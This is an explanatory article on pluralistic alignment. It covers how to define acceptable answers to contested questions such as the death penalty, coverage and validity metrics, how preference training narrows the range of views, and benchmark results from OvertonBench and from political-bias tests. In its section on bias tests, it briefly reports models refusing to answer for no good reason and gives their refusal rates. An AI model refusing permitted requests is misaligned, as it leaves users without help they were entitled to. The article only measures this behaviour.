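# Generating diverse acceptable answers to contested questions for alignment training

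## Contested questions, acceptable answers and training signals

A contested question is one on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is inconclusive. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, answer such questions every day. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use alignment training to shape its answers towards what people want. When people want different things, the usual methods tend to favor one answer. Researchers in pluralistic alignment look for ways to keep the others, and much of their work concerns whether the training data contains several acceptable answers to the same question.

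The question of whether the state should execute people for murder has more than two answers, because people on the same side give different reasons. *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (Oliphant and Cerda, 2026) reports a July 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,554 US adults, in which 66% favored the death penalty and 32% opposed it. In 2014, the polling company Gallup asked Americans to explain their position in their own words, and *Americans* (Swift) lists their reasons. Among supporters, 35% cited "an eye for an eye", 14% said execution saves taxpayers money, and another 14% said murderers deserve it. Opponents mostly held that taking a life is wrong. Some pointed to wrongful convictions, some wanted to leave punishment to God, and some objected to the cost of keeping a prisoner on death row.

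An answer's stance is the side it takes, and its reason is why the person takes that side. The two vary separately, since people cite cost both for and against the death penalty. A supporter who cares about cost would also react differently to proof that life imprisonment is cheaper than one who cares about retribution, so a list of only "for" and "against" leaves out a meaningful difference. Wording varies too, but mostly doesn't matter. "He took a life and should pay with his own" adds nothing to "an eye for an eye". The line between a new reason and a new wording is not sharp, however. Gallup counted "an eye for an eye" and "they deserve it" separately, though arguably both express the same retributive thought. Merging them would reduce the number of reasons by one without any change in people's views.

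In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) built a dataset that keeps these levels apart. They took 762 short opinions on 100 topics from Kialo, a debating site whose users file arguments for and against a claim, and had GPT-4o rewrite each opinion five times in the style of Reddit comments. Then they gave twelve models a rewritten text and asked which opinion it came from. GPT-4o picked the exact opinion 74.8% of the time and the correct side 81.2% of the time, while the strongest model scored 85.4% and 95.0%. The models were much worse at counting opinions. When a paragraph mixed several rewritten texts, no model gave the exact number of distinct opinions more than 36.2% of the time. On the paragraphs that all twelve models got wrong, 71.5% of the answers were too high, apparently because the models counted rewordings of the same opinion as separate opinions.

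These models are from 2024 and 2025, so their rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The human result may matter more. People reading the same paragraphs gave the exact count only 44.0% of the time, and their average error was slightly larger than GPT-4o-mini's. The "true" count depends on how Kialo's users divided the debate, and any statement that a question has, say, six answers depends on a similar division.

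### Where the window ends

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones in *Position*. An answer is correct if it can be conclusively verified, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable (or acceptable, which here means the same) if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Designers may add their own restrictions, for example for safety. The set of all reasonable answers to a question is its Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time.

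The definition of a reasonable answer joins its support and evidence clauses with "or", so an answer needs to satisfy only one of them. A quarter of Pew's respondents said that adequate safeguards prevent the execution of innocent people. Even if a careful inquiry found this to be false, the claim would still be reasonable under the support clause. Some criminologists have suggested that executions make murder more common by brutalizing the public. If the evidence for that is suggestive, the claim is reasonable under the evidence clause, even if almost nobody outside criminology believes it. Neither claim would be reasonable if the definition required both support and evidence.

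Philosophers of education have a similar dispute about which questions teachers should present as controversial. One camp asks only whether people disagree, while the other asks whether each side's position is consistent with reason. Under the first test, if a few dissenters were enough, whether the Holocaust happened would count as controversial.

Someone has to decide which answers are acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping the replies into clusters, and filtering out the unreasonable ones, either with a minimum level of support or by some top-down rule. They give no number for the minimum, and it is hard to see how they could. With a 15% minimum, opposition to the death penalty would be acceptable in the United States as a whole but not among conservative Republicans, of whom 12% oppose it.

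Poll results also depend on how the question is asked. In 2014, Swift reports, 7% of death penalty supporters volunteered deterrence as their reason, or roughly 4% of all adults. In 2026, when Pew asked directly whether the death penalty deters serious crime, 39% said it does. The surveys are twelve years apart, but the difference in format probably explains much of the gap. A 10% threshold would exclude deterrence on the 2014 figure and include it on the 2026 one. A window that is too narrow leaves out views that many people hold, while one that is too wide creates false balance by presenting a weak claim as equal to a strong one. Sorensen and colleagues propose stating how much support or certainty each answer has, but concede that the language models of the time were bad at this.

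### Three aims for a model

Given a window, there are at least three things one might want from a model, and Sorensen and colleagues define each.

Overton pluralism is the aim of presenting every answer in the window in a single response. A model asked about the death penalty would set out the retributive case, the argument from cost, the objection to all killing, the risk of executing an innocent person, and any other answer in the window.

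A model is distributionally pluralistic if its answers, over repeated samples, occur in the same proportions as in a chosen population. If the target is Pew's measurement of US adults, about 66 responses in 100 would favor the death penalty and 32 would oppose it. The target proportions depend on the poll and how it is conducted. In August 2020, Pew ran telephone and online surveys at nearly the same time and found 52% support by telephone and 65% online. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Public Opinion About Death Penalty*, Gallup found 49% in favor and 45% against in October 2026, so a model that matched Pew's 66% would be 17 points above Gallup's figure.

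Steerable pluralism is the aim that a model faithfully take a given perspective when a user asks for it. For example, a user might ask how someone who believes that only God may take a life would view the death penalty. A faithful response opposes it for that reason, without citing crime statistics. Steering towards a group is less clear-cut than steering towards a belief. "Answer as a liberal Democrat" has no single faithful answer on the death penalty, since 38% of liberal Democrats favor it.

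These aims can conflict. A model that always gives the full overview will not reproduce any population's proportions, while one that reproduces them gives each user only one side. On Pew's figures, about two in three users would read only the case for execution. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue in their survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, that each aim therefore needs its own evidence. A model can produce many different answers without covering the views people hold, and a model that changes its answer on request may have changed it to a stereotype.

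### Coverage and validity

For the Overton aim, Wu and Bodhwani pair two measures. Let $O_H$ be the set of views that people support and $O_M$ the set of views that a model produces. The overlap $O_M \cap O_H$ contains the views in both. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_H|}, \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_M|}$$

where the bars mean "the number of views in". Suppose that people hold 6 views on a question, a model lists 8, and 4 of these match different human views. Coverage is 4/6, or about 67%. Validity is 4/8, or 50%.

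Either number alone is easy to raise. If the model adds ten views that nobody holds, coverage stays at 4/6 while validity falls to 4/18. If it offers a single safe view, validity is perfect but coverage is 1/6. Both numbers also depend on what counts as a match. Suppose the six human views comprise three reasons for the death penalty and three against, and the model's four matches include some of each. Matching by stance alone would reduce the six human views to two, both covered, so the same list would score 100% on coverage. Rewordings cause the opposite error, because five phrasings of "an eye for an eye" count as five valid views unless someone removes the duplicates.

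Validity can also be low because the human list omits acceptable answers. The list usually comes from a survey, which records the views people hold and is likely to miss those with suggestive evidence but few adherents. The brutalization claim could well be missing from $O_H$, which would lower the validity score of a model that mentions it.

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure the coverage of a single response without matching texts. They ask people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the response represents their perspective, and count a view as covered when the people who hold it give an average rating of at least 4. That threshold is a choice, but the ranking of models stayed stable when they varied it. An advantage of the method is that the people who hold a view decide whether the response covers it. The method gives no validity score,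 because nobody rates whether the response also contains views that no one holds.

### From a response to a training signal

Responses change a model only when developers turn them into a signal that adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine how probable each next word is. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect example prompts with good responses and train the model to make the words of those responses more probable. The model learns to imitate these examples, so if every example on the death penalty opposes it, the model learns to oppose it.

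Choosing between responses is quicker than writing good ones. Preference data record such choices. A rater sees a prompt with a few responses, called the candidate set, and marks the best one. The choice yields preference pairs, each consisting of the chosen response and one rejected response.

A reward model turns these pairs into a score. It is a second model that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a number $r$, and developers train it so that chosen responses score higher than rejected ones. The usual assumption is that the probability of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

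$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose raters choose between a response for the death penalty and one against it, and split 66 to 32. The best-fitting difference between the two responses' scores is $\ln(66/32)$, about 0.72 in favor of the first. A population in which everyone leaned mildly towards the death penalty and chose a little erratically would produce the same difference, so the scores don't show that a third of the raters firmly disagree. This is what Sorensen and colleagues mean when they object that such methods treat human variation as noise.

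Reinforcement learning then uses the score. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more probable. Left unchecked, this tends to find strange texts that happen to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training maximizes

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

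where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities that $\pi$ gives to responses have moved from those of $\pi_0$. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving. A small $\beta$ lets a modest majority among raters grow into a much larger one among the model's responses. A large $\beta$ holds the model near its starting point, which is no help to diversity if the starting point was already one-sided.

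Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model. For each preference pair, it raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring both probabilities against the starting model. A constant $\beta$ again controls how far training moves the model from that starting point. DPO is simpler to run and takes less compute, but in its basic form it learns only from preference pairs that have already been collected.

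Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards several of a model's responses to the same prompt relative to each other. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. With rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the average is 0.4 and the adjusted values are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4, so training makes the last response more probable and the first less probable. If all the responses earn the same reward, every adjusted value is zero and the rewards provide no training signal for that prompt. The rewards can come from a reward model or another scoring rule. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes using GRPO with rewards designed for Overton pluralism.

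Training with preference pairs, DPO or GRPO relies on differences between responses that have already been produced. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model that writes the candidates hardly ever produces the religious reply, raters will rarely be able to choose it, and the dataset will contain few comparisons from which a model could learn that anyone wanted it. The paper compares this to offering only an apple and a banana to someone who wants a mamey, then recording a preference for apples when they pick the apple.

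Candidate sets are small, typically at most four responses, and developers usually draw them independently from a model. Suppose that a model argues for the death penalty in 5% of its responses. The probability that a set of four contains no such response is $0.95^4$, or about 81%. Raters who favor the death penalty could then choose a response that agrees with them in fewer than one in five sets, although they are a majority in Pew's survey. Hiring more raters, or more varied ones, doesn't fix this. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a dataset can have diverse participants and still let them express only a narrow range of opinions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the narrow range of responses to what models write by default rather than to a lack of knowledge, and they propose generating the candidates together so that each response makes similar ones less likely.

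## How many answers people accept, and how many one response represents

The number of responses a candidate set needs depends on how many acceptable answers the question has. Poole-Dayan and colleagues estimated the number of acceptable answers to 60 questions when they built OvertonBench, a benchmark for how well a single response covers those answers. Fifteen of the questions come from Model Slant, a study of how politically biased people find chatbots, and are on political topics such as gun control, tariffs and the death penalty. The other 45 come from PRISM, a collection of questions that people from many countries asked chatbots, and include "Do you believe in God?", "Should children look after parents in their old age?" and "Are there aliens?"

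The researchers picked questions that divide people. They tried the 30 Model Slant questions on 100 people and dropped those on which nearly everyone agreed, most people were neutral, or hardly anyone thought the issue important. Their counts are therefore probably higher than they would be for a typical user question.

The main study had 1,208 participants in the United States, chosen to represent the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each participant got three questions at random, so about 60 people answered each one. A participant first wrote an opinion of 75 to 300 characters, then read responses from eight language models and rated how well each represented their perspective. Finally, they voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten opinions that other people had written.

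Sixty people are enough to find common views but not rare ones. A view that 5% of the population holds has about a 95% chance of appearing among 60 random people. For a view that 1% holds, the chance is about 45%.

### Grouping people by their votes

The researchers identified the distinct views on a question by grouping people instead of texts, using a method adapted from Polis, an online tool for large public discussions. If two people agree with the same statements and disagree with the same statements, they probably hold the same view, even if they would word it differently. This method has the advantage that no language model has to judge whether two opinions are the same, which models did poorly when tested on PERSPECTRA.

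The algorithm records each vote as 1 (agree), −1 (disagree) or 0 (neutral). It computes the distance between two people only from statements that both voted on, and corrects for people who cast few votes. Then it sorts people into groups around centers. A person who lies too far from every center starts a new group, and the algorithm merges groups that are nearly alike.

For each question, the researchers tried different combinations of three settings: the maximum number of groups at the start (10 or 20), the distance cutoff, and the minimum group size (one, three or five members). They kept the combination with the highest silhouette score, which compares people's distance to their own group with their distance to the nearest other group and runs from −1 to 1. The average score was 0.38, which they describe as moderate separation with some overlap.

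As a check, the researchers compared how people voted on statements from their own group and from other groups. People approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and disapproved of 6%. For statements from other groups, they approved of 49% and disapproved of 38%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the algorithm had formed the groups from these same votes, and it would find people with similar votes in almost any data. A check on votes that weren't used to form the groups would be more convincing. The 49% approval still suggests that many groups share part of a view. The researchers think the algorithm may have separated similar views that differ in their details.

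The votes are also sparse. If two people each voted on the minimum of ten statements, chosen at random from about 60, they would have fewer than two statements in common on average. That is very little to compute a distance from, and it could make someone look like an outlier by chance. Participants could cast more than ten votes, which would increase the overlap.

Other researchers group the opinions themselves. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, a benchmark by Mundada and colleagues that clusters single opinions from crowd discussions and has a model judge which clusters a response expresses. Someone who supports the death penalty for reasons of both retribution and cost could contribute opinions to two clusters in PluralEval, while OvertonBench would put that person in exactly one. The two methods would therefore give different counts for the same people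 and question.

### What one response covers

One of the political questions was whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. The algorithm found six views. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws to reduce violence, and about 5% accepted some regulation but affirmed the right to own guns. The remaining third of participants held the other four views.

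Suppose that a response represents only the first two views. Its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compute a weighted version, in which each view counts in proportion to the number of people who hold it. Here this gives 0.61 + 0.05, or about 0.66. In general, for a question with $K$ views,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k, \qquad \text{weighted coverage} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k c_k$$

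where $w_k$ is the share of participants who hold view $k$, and $c_k$ is 1 if those participants give the response an average rating of at least 4 and 0 otherwise. The OvertonScore of a model is its average coverage over all the questions.

The example matches the actual result for OpenAI's o4-mini on this question. The other seven models scored zero, so not even the 61% who wanted stricter laws felt that those responses mostly represented them.

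The table gives the scores of all eight models, after a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of each question.

| Model | All 60 questions | All 60, weighted | 15 political questions | 45 PRISM questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.397 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
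| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

In the first column, only Gemma's score differs significantly from the average. The rankings also differ between the two sets of questions. DeepSeek V3 scores lowest on the political questions and highest on the PRISM questions, while o4-mini scores highest on the political questions and second to last on PRISM. A developer who wants the model with the best coverage would need to know what its users will ask about.

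The more robust result is that every model covers well under half of the views. Converting this share into a count requires the number of views per question, $K$. A response that covers exactly one view scores $1/K$, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues report that covering one view per question would give an average of 0.169. If this is the average of $1/K$, the harmonic mean of $K$ is 1/0.169, or about 5.9 views.

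The reported average cluster counts are 7.1 for the PRISM questions and 9.6 for the political ones, or about 7.7 overall. This is consistent with a harmonic mean of about six, because a harmonic mean gives more weight to small numbers and is never above the ordinary average. For the political questions, the published counts range from 3, on transgender rights, to 19, on firing government workers, with an ordinary average of 9.6 and a harmonic mean of 7.2. For the whole benchmark, "about six" and "about eight" views per question are both fair summaries, and a typical response represents two or three of them.

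On average, 52% of participants hold the most common view on a question. With about 60 participants and 7.7 views per question, the remaining views have around four people each. A hypothetical response that satisfied only the largest group on every question would get a weighted score of 0.524, and seven of the eight models scored lower. So the models' low scores are partly due to often failing to represent the most common view, not only to leaving out rare ones.

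Poole-Dayan and colleagues also pooled the eight models, counting a view as covered if at least one of the eight responses represented it. Pooling raised coverage to 0.687, or 0.768 when weighted. This is perhaps the study's most useful result for preference data. Even if raters could choose among eight responses from eight different models, twice as many as a typical candidate set contains, almost a third of the views would not be represented by any response. Eight responses from a single model would probably cover fewer views.

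### How the clusters and the threshold move the count

Some of the "views" belong to one person, since a group could have a single member. On a question about Russia as an ally, the algorithm found eight views. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of them and scored 0.5, but its weighted score was 0.068. With about 60 participants, 6.8% is four people, so each of the four views belonged to one person. If those four groups had been excluded, the same response would have covered none of the remaining four views.

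On a question about gay conversion, by contrast, covering more views barely raised the weighted score. Three models covered two of the 13 views and the other five covered three to five, but all eight had weighted scores between 0.82 and 0.87 because they all satisfied one very large group. Each additional view added only about 0.016, or one person in about 60.

Participants held nine views on the death penalty. DeepSeek R1 covered four of them, but only 6.6% of participants held those four. The best model, o4-mini, covered six, held by 46%, so even the best response left out the views of more than half of the participants. A view held by one person in 60 hardly satisfies the support clause in Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer. A minimum group size of three would fit that clause better, though it would discard some views that are rare in a sample of 60 but held by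 many people nationwide.

One-person groups also pass the threshold more easily in one respect. Suppose half of the people who hold a view rate a response 4 and the other half rate it 3. As one group, they average 3.5, and the response doesn't cover their view. If the algorithm splits them into one-person groups, the response covers half of the resulting views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues mention a similar explanation for the poor results on majority views, which is that people who share a view don't all agree on whether a response represents it. Larger groups tended to give slightly higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.25, but size was not the main influence.

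In their formal definition, the researchers count a view as covered if a majority of its holders feel represented, but in practice they require an average rating of at least 4, which is stricter. If five people give ratings of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, a majority feels fully represented, yet the average is only 3.4. An average of at least 4 requires at least half of the group to give a rating of 4 or 5.

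They repeated the analysis with thresholds from 3.6 to 3.9 to see whether the ranking of the models would change. The three best models stayed on top, but the full ranking was less stable. The median Kendall correlation between the new rankings and the original was 0.64, which for eight models means about 5 of the 28 possible pairs swapped places. The test covers only the order of the models. A lower threshold can only raise coverage, so the 0.35–0.41 range is specific to a threshold of 4.

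The maximum score is 1.0, but it's unclear whether one response could reach it. It would need an average rating of 4 from every group, including groups that reject each other's views. Someone who wants stricter gun laws might see their argument stated fairly in one paragraph out of six and still give a 3, because most of the response argues for something else. The gap between 0.39 and 1.0 therefore reflects both views that the models left out and views that they mentioned too briefly to satisfy the people who hold them.

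### An automated judge and newer models

Developers have since replaced all eight models. Asking a thousand people again for each new model would be expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict the ratings. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicts a participant's rating of one response from the participant's written opinion and their ratings of the seven other responses to the same question. They did this only for the 15 political questions.

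The judge's predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. The rounded average of the participant's seven other ratings was off by 0.70 points, so most of the judge's accuracy comes from knowing how the participant rated other responses. A participant who had rated nothing would be much harder to predict.

The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the models' scores from human ratings and their scores from predicted ratings. To calculate it, they replaced the human ratings of one model at a time with predictions, kept the human ratings of the other seven, and compared the resulting ranking with the original. This makes a high correlation likely, because seven of the eight scores were based on human ratings in both rankings.

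They also published the judge's predicted score for each model. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between predicted and human scores is only about 0.26, mainly because the judge put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first and people put it seventh. Without Claude, the correlation is about 0.68. The researchers recommend using the judge as a first filter to pick the best four to six candidates for a human study, which seems to be about the most it can be used for. Three of the judge's top four models were also in the human top four, but only one of its top two was in the human top two.

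With this judge they scored three newer models on the political questions. Grok-4 got 0.348, GPT-5.1 got 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro got 0.188, the lowest score of all eleven models. o4-mini stayed first with 0.362. The eight older models' scores in this comparison are all exactly 0.004 above their human scores, so it apparently compares predictions for the new models with human ratings for the old ones. The judge was off by up to 0.10 for a single model, so the order of o4-mini, Grok-4 and GPT-5.1 is uncertain. Still, these results don't suggest that the newer models cover most of the views.

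*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* describes a later run on all 60 questions, with the judge prompt modified to accommodate responses that present several perspectives. The paper calls this an "adjusted evaluation setting", and the scores from this run are not directly comparable with the ones above.

### Neutrality is not coverage

A response can be politically neutral without representing anyone. "This is a complex issue on which thoughtful people disagree" favors neither party, but few people on either side would say it represents their perspective. A response that sets out five arguments in detail covers more views, but might look biased if three of the arguments come from the left.

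Model Slant measures perceived bias by asking people to compare two responses and judge their political slant. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning, and that a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared the slant scores with OvertonScores for the seven models and 15 questions that the two studies share. A slant score of 0 is neutral, and all seven models had negative scores, which indicate a lean towards Democratic views. The correlation was −0.41, meaning that models closer to neutral tended to have lower coverage. o4-mini had the highest coverage on these questions and ranked as the second most slanted model in Model Slant.

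The researchers see a potential trade-off between neutrality and coverage, but seven models are too few to establish one. If the two measures were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur more than a third of the time. The comparison does show that a model can do badly on one measure and well on the other, since o4-mini scored badly on neutrality and best on coverage. A developer who tests only for slant therefore can't assume that coverage will follow.

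Two large developers have published tests of political bias, but neither test measures coverage as OvertonBench defines it. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in each pair ask for help from opposing political perspectives, such as an essay supporting the Democratic health care policy and one supporting the Republican policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then grades the responses to each pair on three measures.

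The main measure is even-handedness, which is whether both responses are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. A model could get a perfect score by writing two equally good essays that each represent only one side, so even-handedness is closer to steerable pluralism than to Overton pluralism. Llama 4 Maverick had by far the lowest even-handedness score but about average coverage in OvertonBench.

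The second measure, opposing perspectives, is closer to coverage because it is the share of responses that acknowledge the other side through caveats or counterarguments. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its responses and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Anthropic corrected the Sonnet 4.5 figure from 28% eleven days after publication. But a response needs to acknowledge only one other side, and one sentence beginning with "however" may be enough. The third measure is how often a model refuses to help, which ranged from almost never for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

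Anthropic's own model graded these responses, including those of other Claude models. When GPT-5 graded even-handedness, it agreed with Anthropic's model 92% of the time, more often than human graders agreed with each other in a similar test (85%). Anthropic's later *Election safeguards update* reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Having scores this close to the maximum makes it hard to distinguish newer models, and the test doesn't measure how many views their responses cover.

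OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 thinking scores responses from 0 to 1, where lower is better, based on five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering perspectives unequally, and refusing to answer for no good reason. The worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

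Of OpenAI's forms of bias, only "asymmetric coverage" concerns missing views. It applies when a response leaves out or plays down a legitimate perspective and the user didn't ask for only one side. OpenAI found it to be one of the three most common forms. The grader doesn't compare the response with a list of views that people hold, so it has to judge which perspectives are legitimate and whether one is missing. A response on the death penalty that gave the standard Democratic and Republican positions equal space could do well and still leave out most of the nine views that people held.

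### When people accept several responses

The participants in OvertonBench wrote their own beliefs, but people can also find an answer acceptable without believing it. All the participants were from the United States. Wu and Bodhwani classified only four studies as tests of Overton pluralism against an actual human population, and none of the four examined separate countries or subgroups.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked people in Malaysia which responses they would accept. One of their examples is the year the country became independent. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and, at the time, Singapore joined. Someone from Sabah might well accept 1963, and training on the most popular answer could remove that answer.

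The researchers collected topics from Malaysian online forums, social media and podcasts, and used a language model to turn them into prompts. Three small models each wrote a response to every prompt. One response was supposed to agree, one to disagree and one to take a balanced position, but the responses didn't always match these stances, and on sensitive prompts all three were sometimes cautious. Three participants marked each response as acceptable or not, and could accept as many as they liked. The final data contain 20 participants, 107 prompts and 963 ratings.

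On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two of the three raters accepted at least two of the same three responses. Chua and colleagues conclude that choosing a single winner discards other responses with majority support, which they call "hidden consensus". This is true of their data almost by definition, but it points to a real weakness of preference pairs. A rater who finds both responses acceptable still has to reject one, and the pair records only the rejection.

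The researchers go further and argue that the pattern reflects different cultural, historical or regional perspectives. The 79% can't support this, because people who accept most of what they read would produce the same figure. Participants marked 625 of the 963 responses as acceptable, or 64.9%. Suppose that each rating were an independent draw with this probability $p$, regardless of the prompt, the response or the rater. The probability that at least two of three raters accept a given response would be

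$$q = 3p^2 - 2p^3 \approx 0.717$$

and the probability that at least two of the three responses pass that test would be

$$3q^2 - 2q^3 \approx 0.805.$$

This comes to about 86 of the 107 prompts. Chua and colleagues observed 85. The same calculation comes close to their other counts too:

| Result | Observed | Expected from independent ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with no response that a majority accepts | 1 | 2.4 |
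| Prompts with exactly one | 21 | 18.4 |
| Prompts with two or three | 85 | 86.1 |
| Prompts with at least two responses that all three raters accept | 23 | 19.6 |
| Sets of three responses in which a participant accepts more than one | 225 of 321 | 230 of 321 |

These counts look the same whether or not groups of people disagree systematically, so they don't show that the participants answered at random. Systematic disagreement would appear as a pattern in who accepts which responses, for example if participants from Sabah and Sarawak accepted a response that participants from the peninsula rejected. With three randomly assigned raters per prompt and 20 participants in total, the study is too small to look for such patterns.

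Chua and colleagues checked whether people who accepted more responses were less selective, and found no detectable relation between the number of responses a participant accepted and how often those choices agreed with the majority. This is weak evidence because when two-thirds of all ratings are "acceptable", a person who accepts nearly everything will usually agree with the majority.

The written justifications are better evidence. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three raters accepted a response with pragmatic advice. Two also accepted a response that weighed moral principle against career obligations, because it offered realistic options. The responses are different, but the same person could hold both views. Counting accepted responses is therefore different from counting the views that divide people, which the clusters in OvertonBench are meant to capture.

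### A smaller window in medicine

Coverage looks much better in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026), which tested twelve models on 50 medical dilemmas. Each dilemma offers two reasonable options that favor different values. The values are autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. In one psychiatric emergency, beneficence and nonmaleficence favor holding the patient against their will, while autonomy and justice favor letting them go.

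The researchers adapted the OvertonScore to these cases. They treated the values on each side as the Overton window, used a language model to find which values a response discusses, and averaged the coverage of the two sides. A response to the psychiatric case that discusses beneficence, nonmaleficence and autonomy but not justice covers 2/2 of one side and 1/2 of the other, so it scores 0.75. The average score across all models was 0.86.

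This is more than twice the average in OvertonBench, but the two numbers measure different things. A medical case has at most four values, which the researchers fixed in advance, and a response gets full credit for a value if even one sentence discusses it. No physician or patient said whether the response represented their view. Two physicians who care most about avoiding harm might disagree about which option is more harmful, but their views would count as one. When the researchers measured how much of each response dealt with the values, the average fell to 0.61. They suggest that models may write more about the values that support their own recommendation.

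Even this small window depends partly on judgment. Eight physicians relabeled the cases without seeing the original labels and matched them 70% of the time. Most disagreements between the physicians were about whether an option affected a value at all, which can determine whether that value belongs in the window.

The models' recommendations varied far less than their reasons. Chandak and colleagues asked each model about every case ten times at a temperature of 1.0. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases. A panel of 25 US physicians was much more divided. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option had the support of more than 70% of the panel. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians most. A patient who asked the same model again would usually read about values on both sides and get the same advice as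 before.

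## Prompting experiments: how many views one model can list

A model may be able to list many more views on request than it gives in response to an ordinary question, and a developer who wants varied training data from a single model needs to know how many it can list. *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?* (Hayati, Lee and colleagues, 2023; revised 2024) introduced this as a research problem. Its main counts come from GPT-4. Current models are far stronger, so the counts no longer describe what the best models can do, but anyone who repeats the exercise will face the same counting problems.

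### Naming the value behind an opinion

People's opinions often follow from what they value, so Hayati and colleagues tried to get more varied opinions from a model with criteria-based prompting. They ask the model to name the values or considerations behind each opinion (the "criteria") before it writes the reason. The prompt contains a statement, such as "You are expected to do what you are told", and a request for as many opinions as possible from different people. Each opinion needs a stance, a few criteria and a reason.

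GPT-4 gave one opinion agreeing with that statement that said obedience is a sign of respect and helps maintain order, and it listed obedience, authority and respect as the criteria. One of its disagreeing opinions was that always doing as you are told can stifle creativity, with creativity and innovation as the criteria.

The researchers describe the method as thinking of the criteria before forming the opinion. But their output format puts the stance first, then the criteria, then the reason. A language model writes from left to right, so the criteria can shape the reason but not the stance.

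The researchers compared a prompt that also asked for criteria with a free-form prompt that asked only for stances and reasons. They turned each reason into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the cosine distance between all pairs. A larger average means more varied reasons. On statements about social norms, asking for criteria raised the average from 0.195 to 0.267 for GPT-3, but only from 0.388 to 0.392 for GPT-4. Both prompts included one worked example with ten opinions. Without the example, asking for criteria made GPT-4's reasons less varied (0.289, against 0.318 for the free-form prompt).

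Crowdworkers barely noticed a difference either. They compared sets of opinions that GPT-3.5 had written with each prompt, and chose the criteria-based set in about 86 of 160 comparisons. So the method seems to have mostly helped weaker models, and there is little reason to expect it to help much now.

### Asking for more opinions in steps

Hayati and colleagues then tested when GPT-4 would stop producing new ideas. In step-by-step recall, the model first writes one opinion on a statement. The researchers put this opinion into the next prompt as the start of a list, and ask for a list of two, then five, then eight, and so on up to 20. At each step they count the distinct criteria, using GPT-4 to group similar ones, such as "joy" and "happiness", into a single cluster. If the number of clusters stops rising as the list grows, the model may have reached its limit, which they call the saturation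 point.

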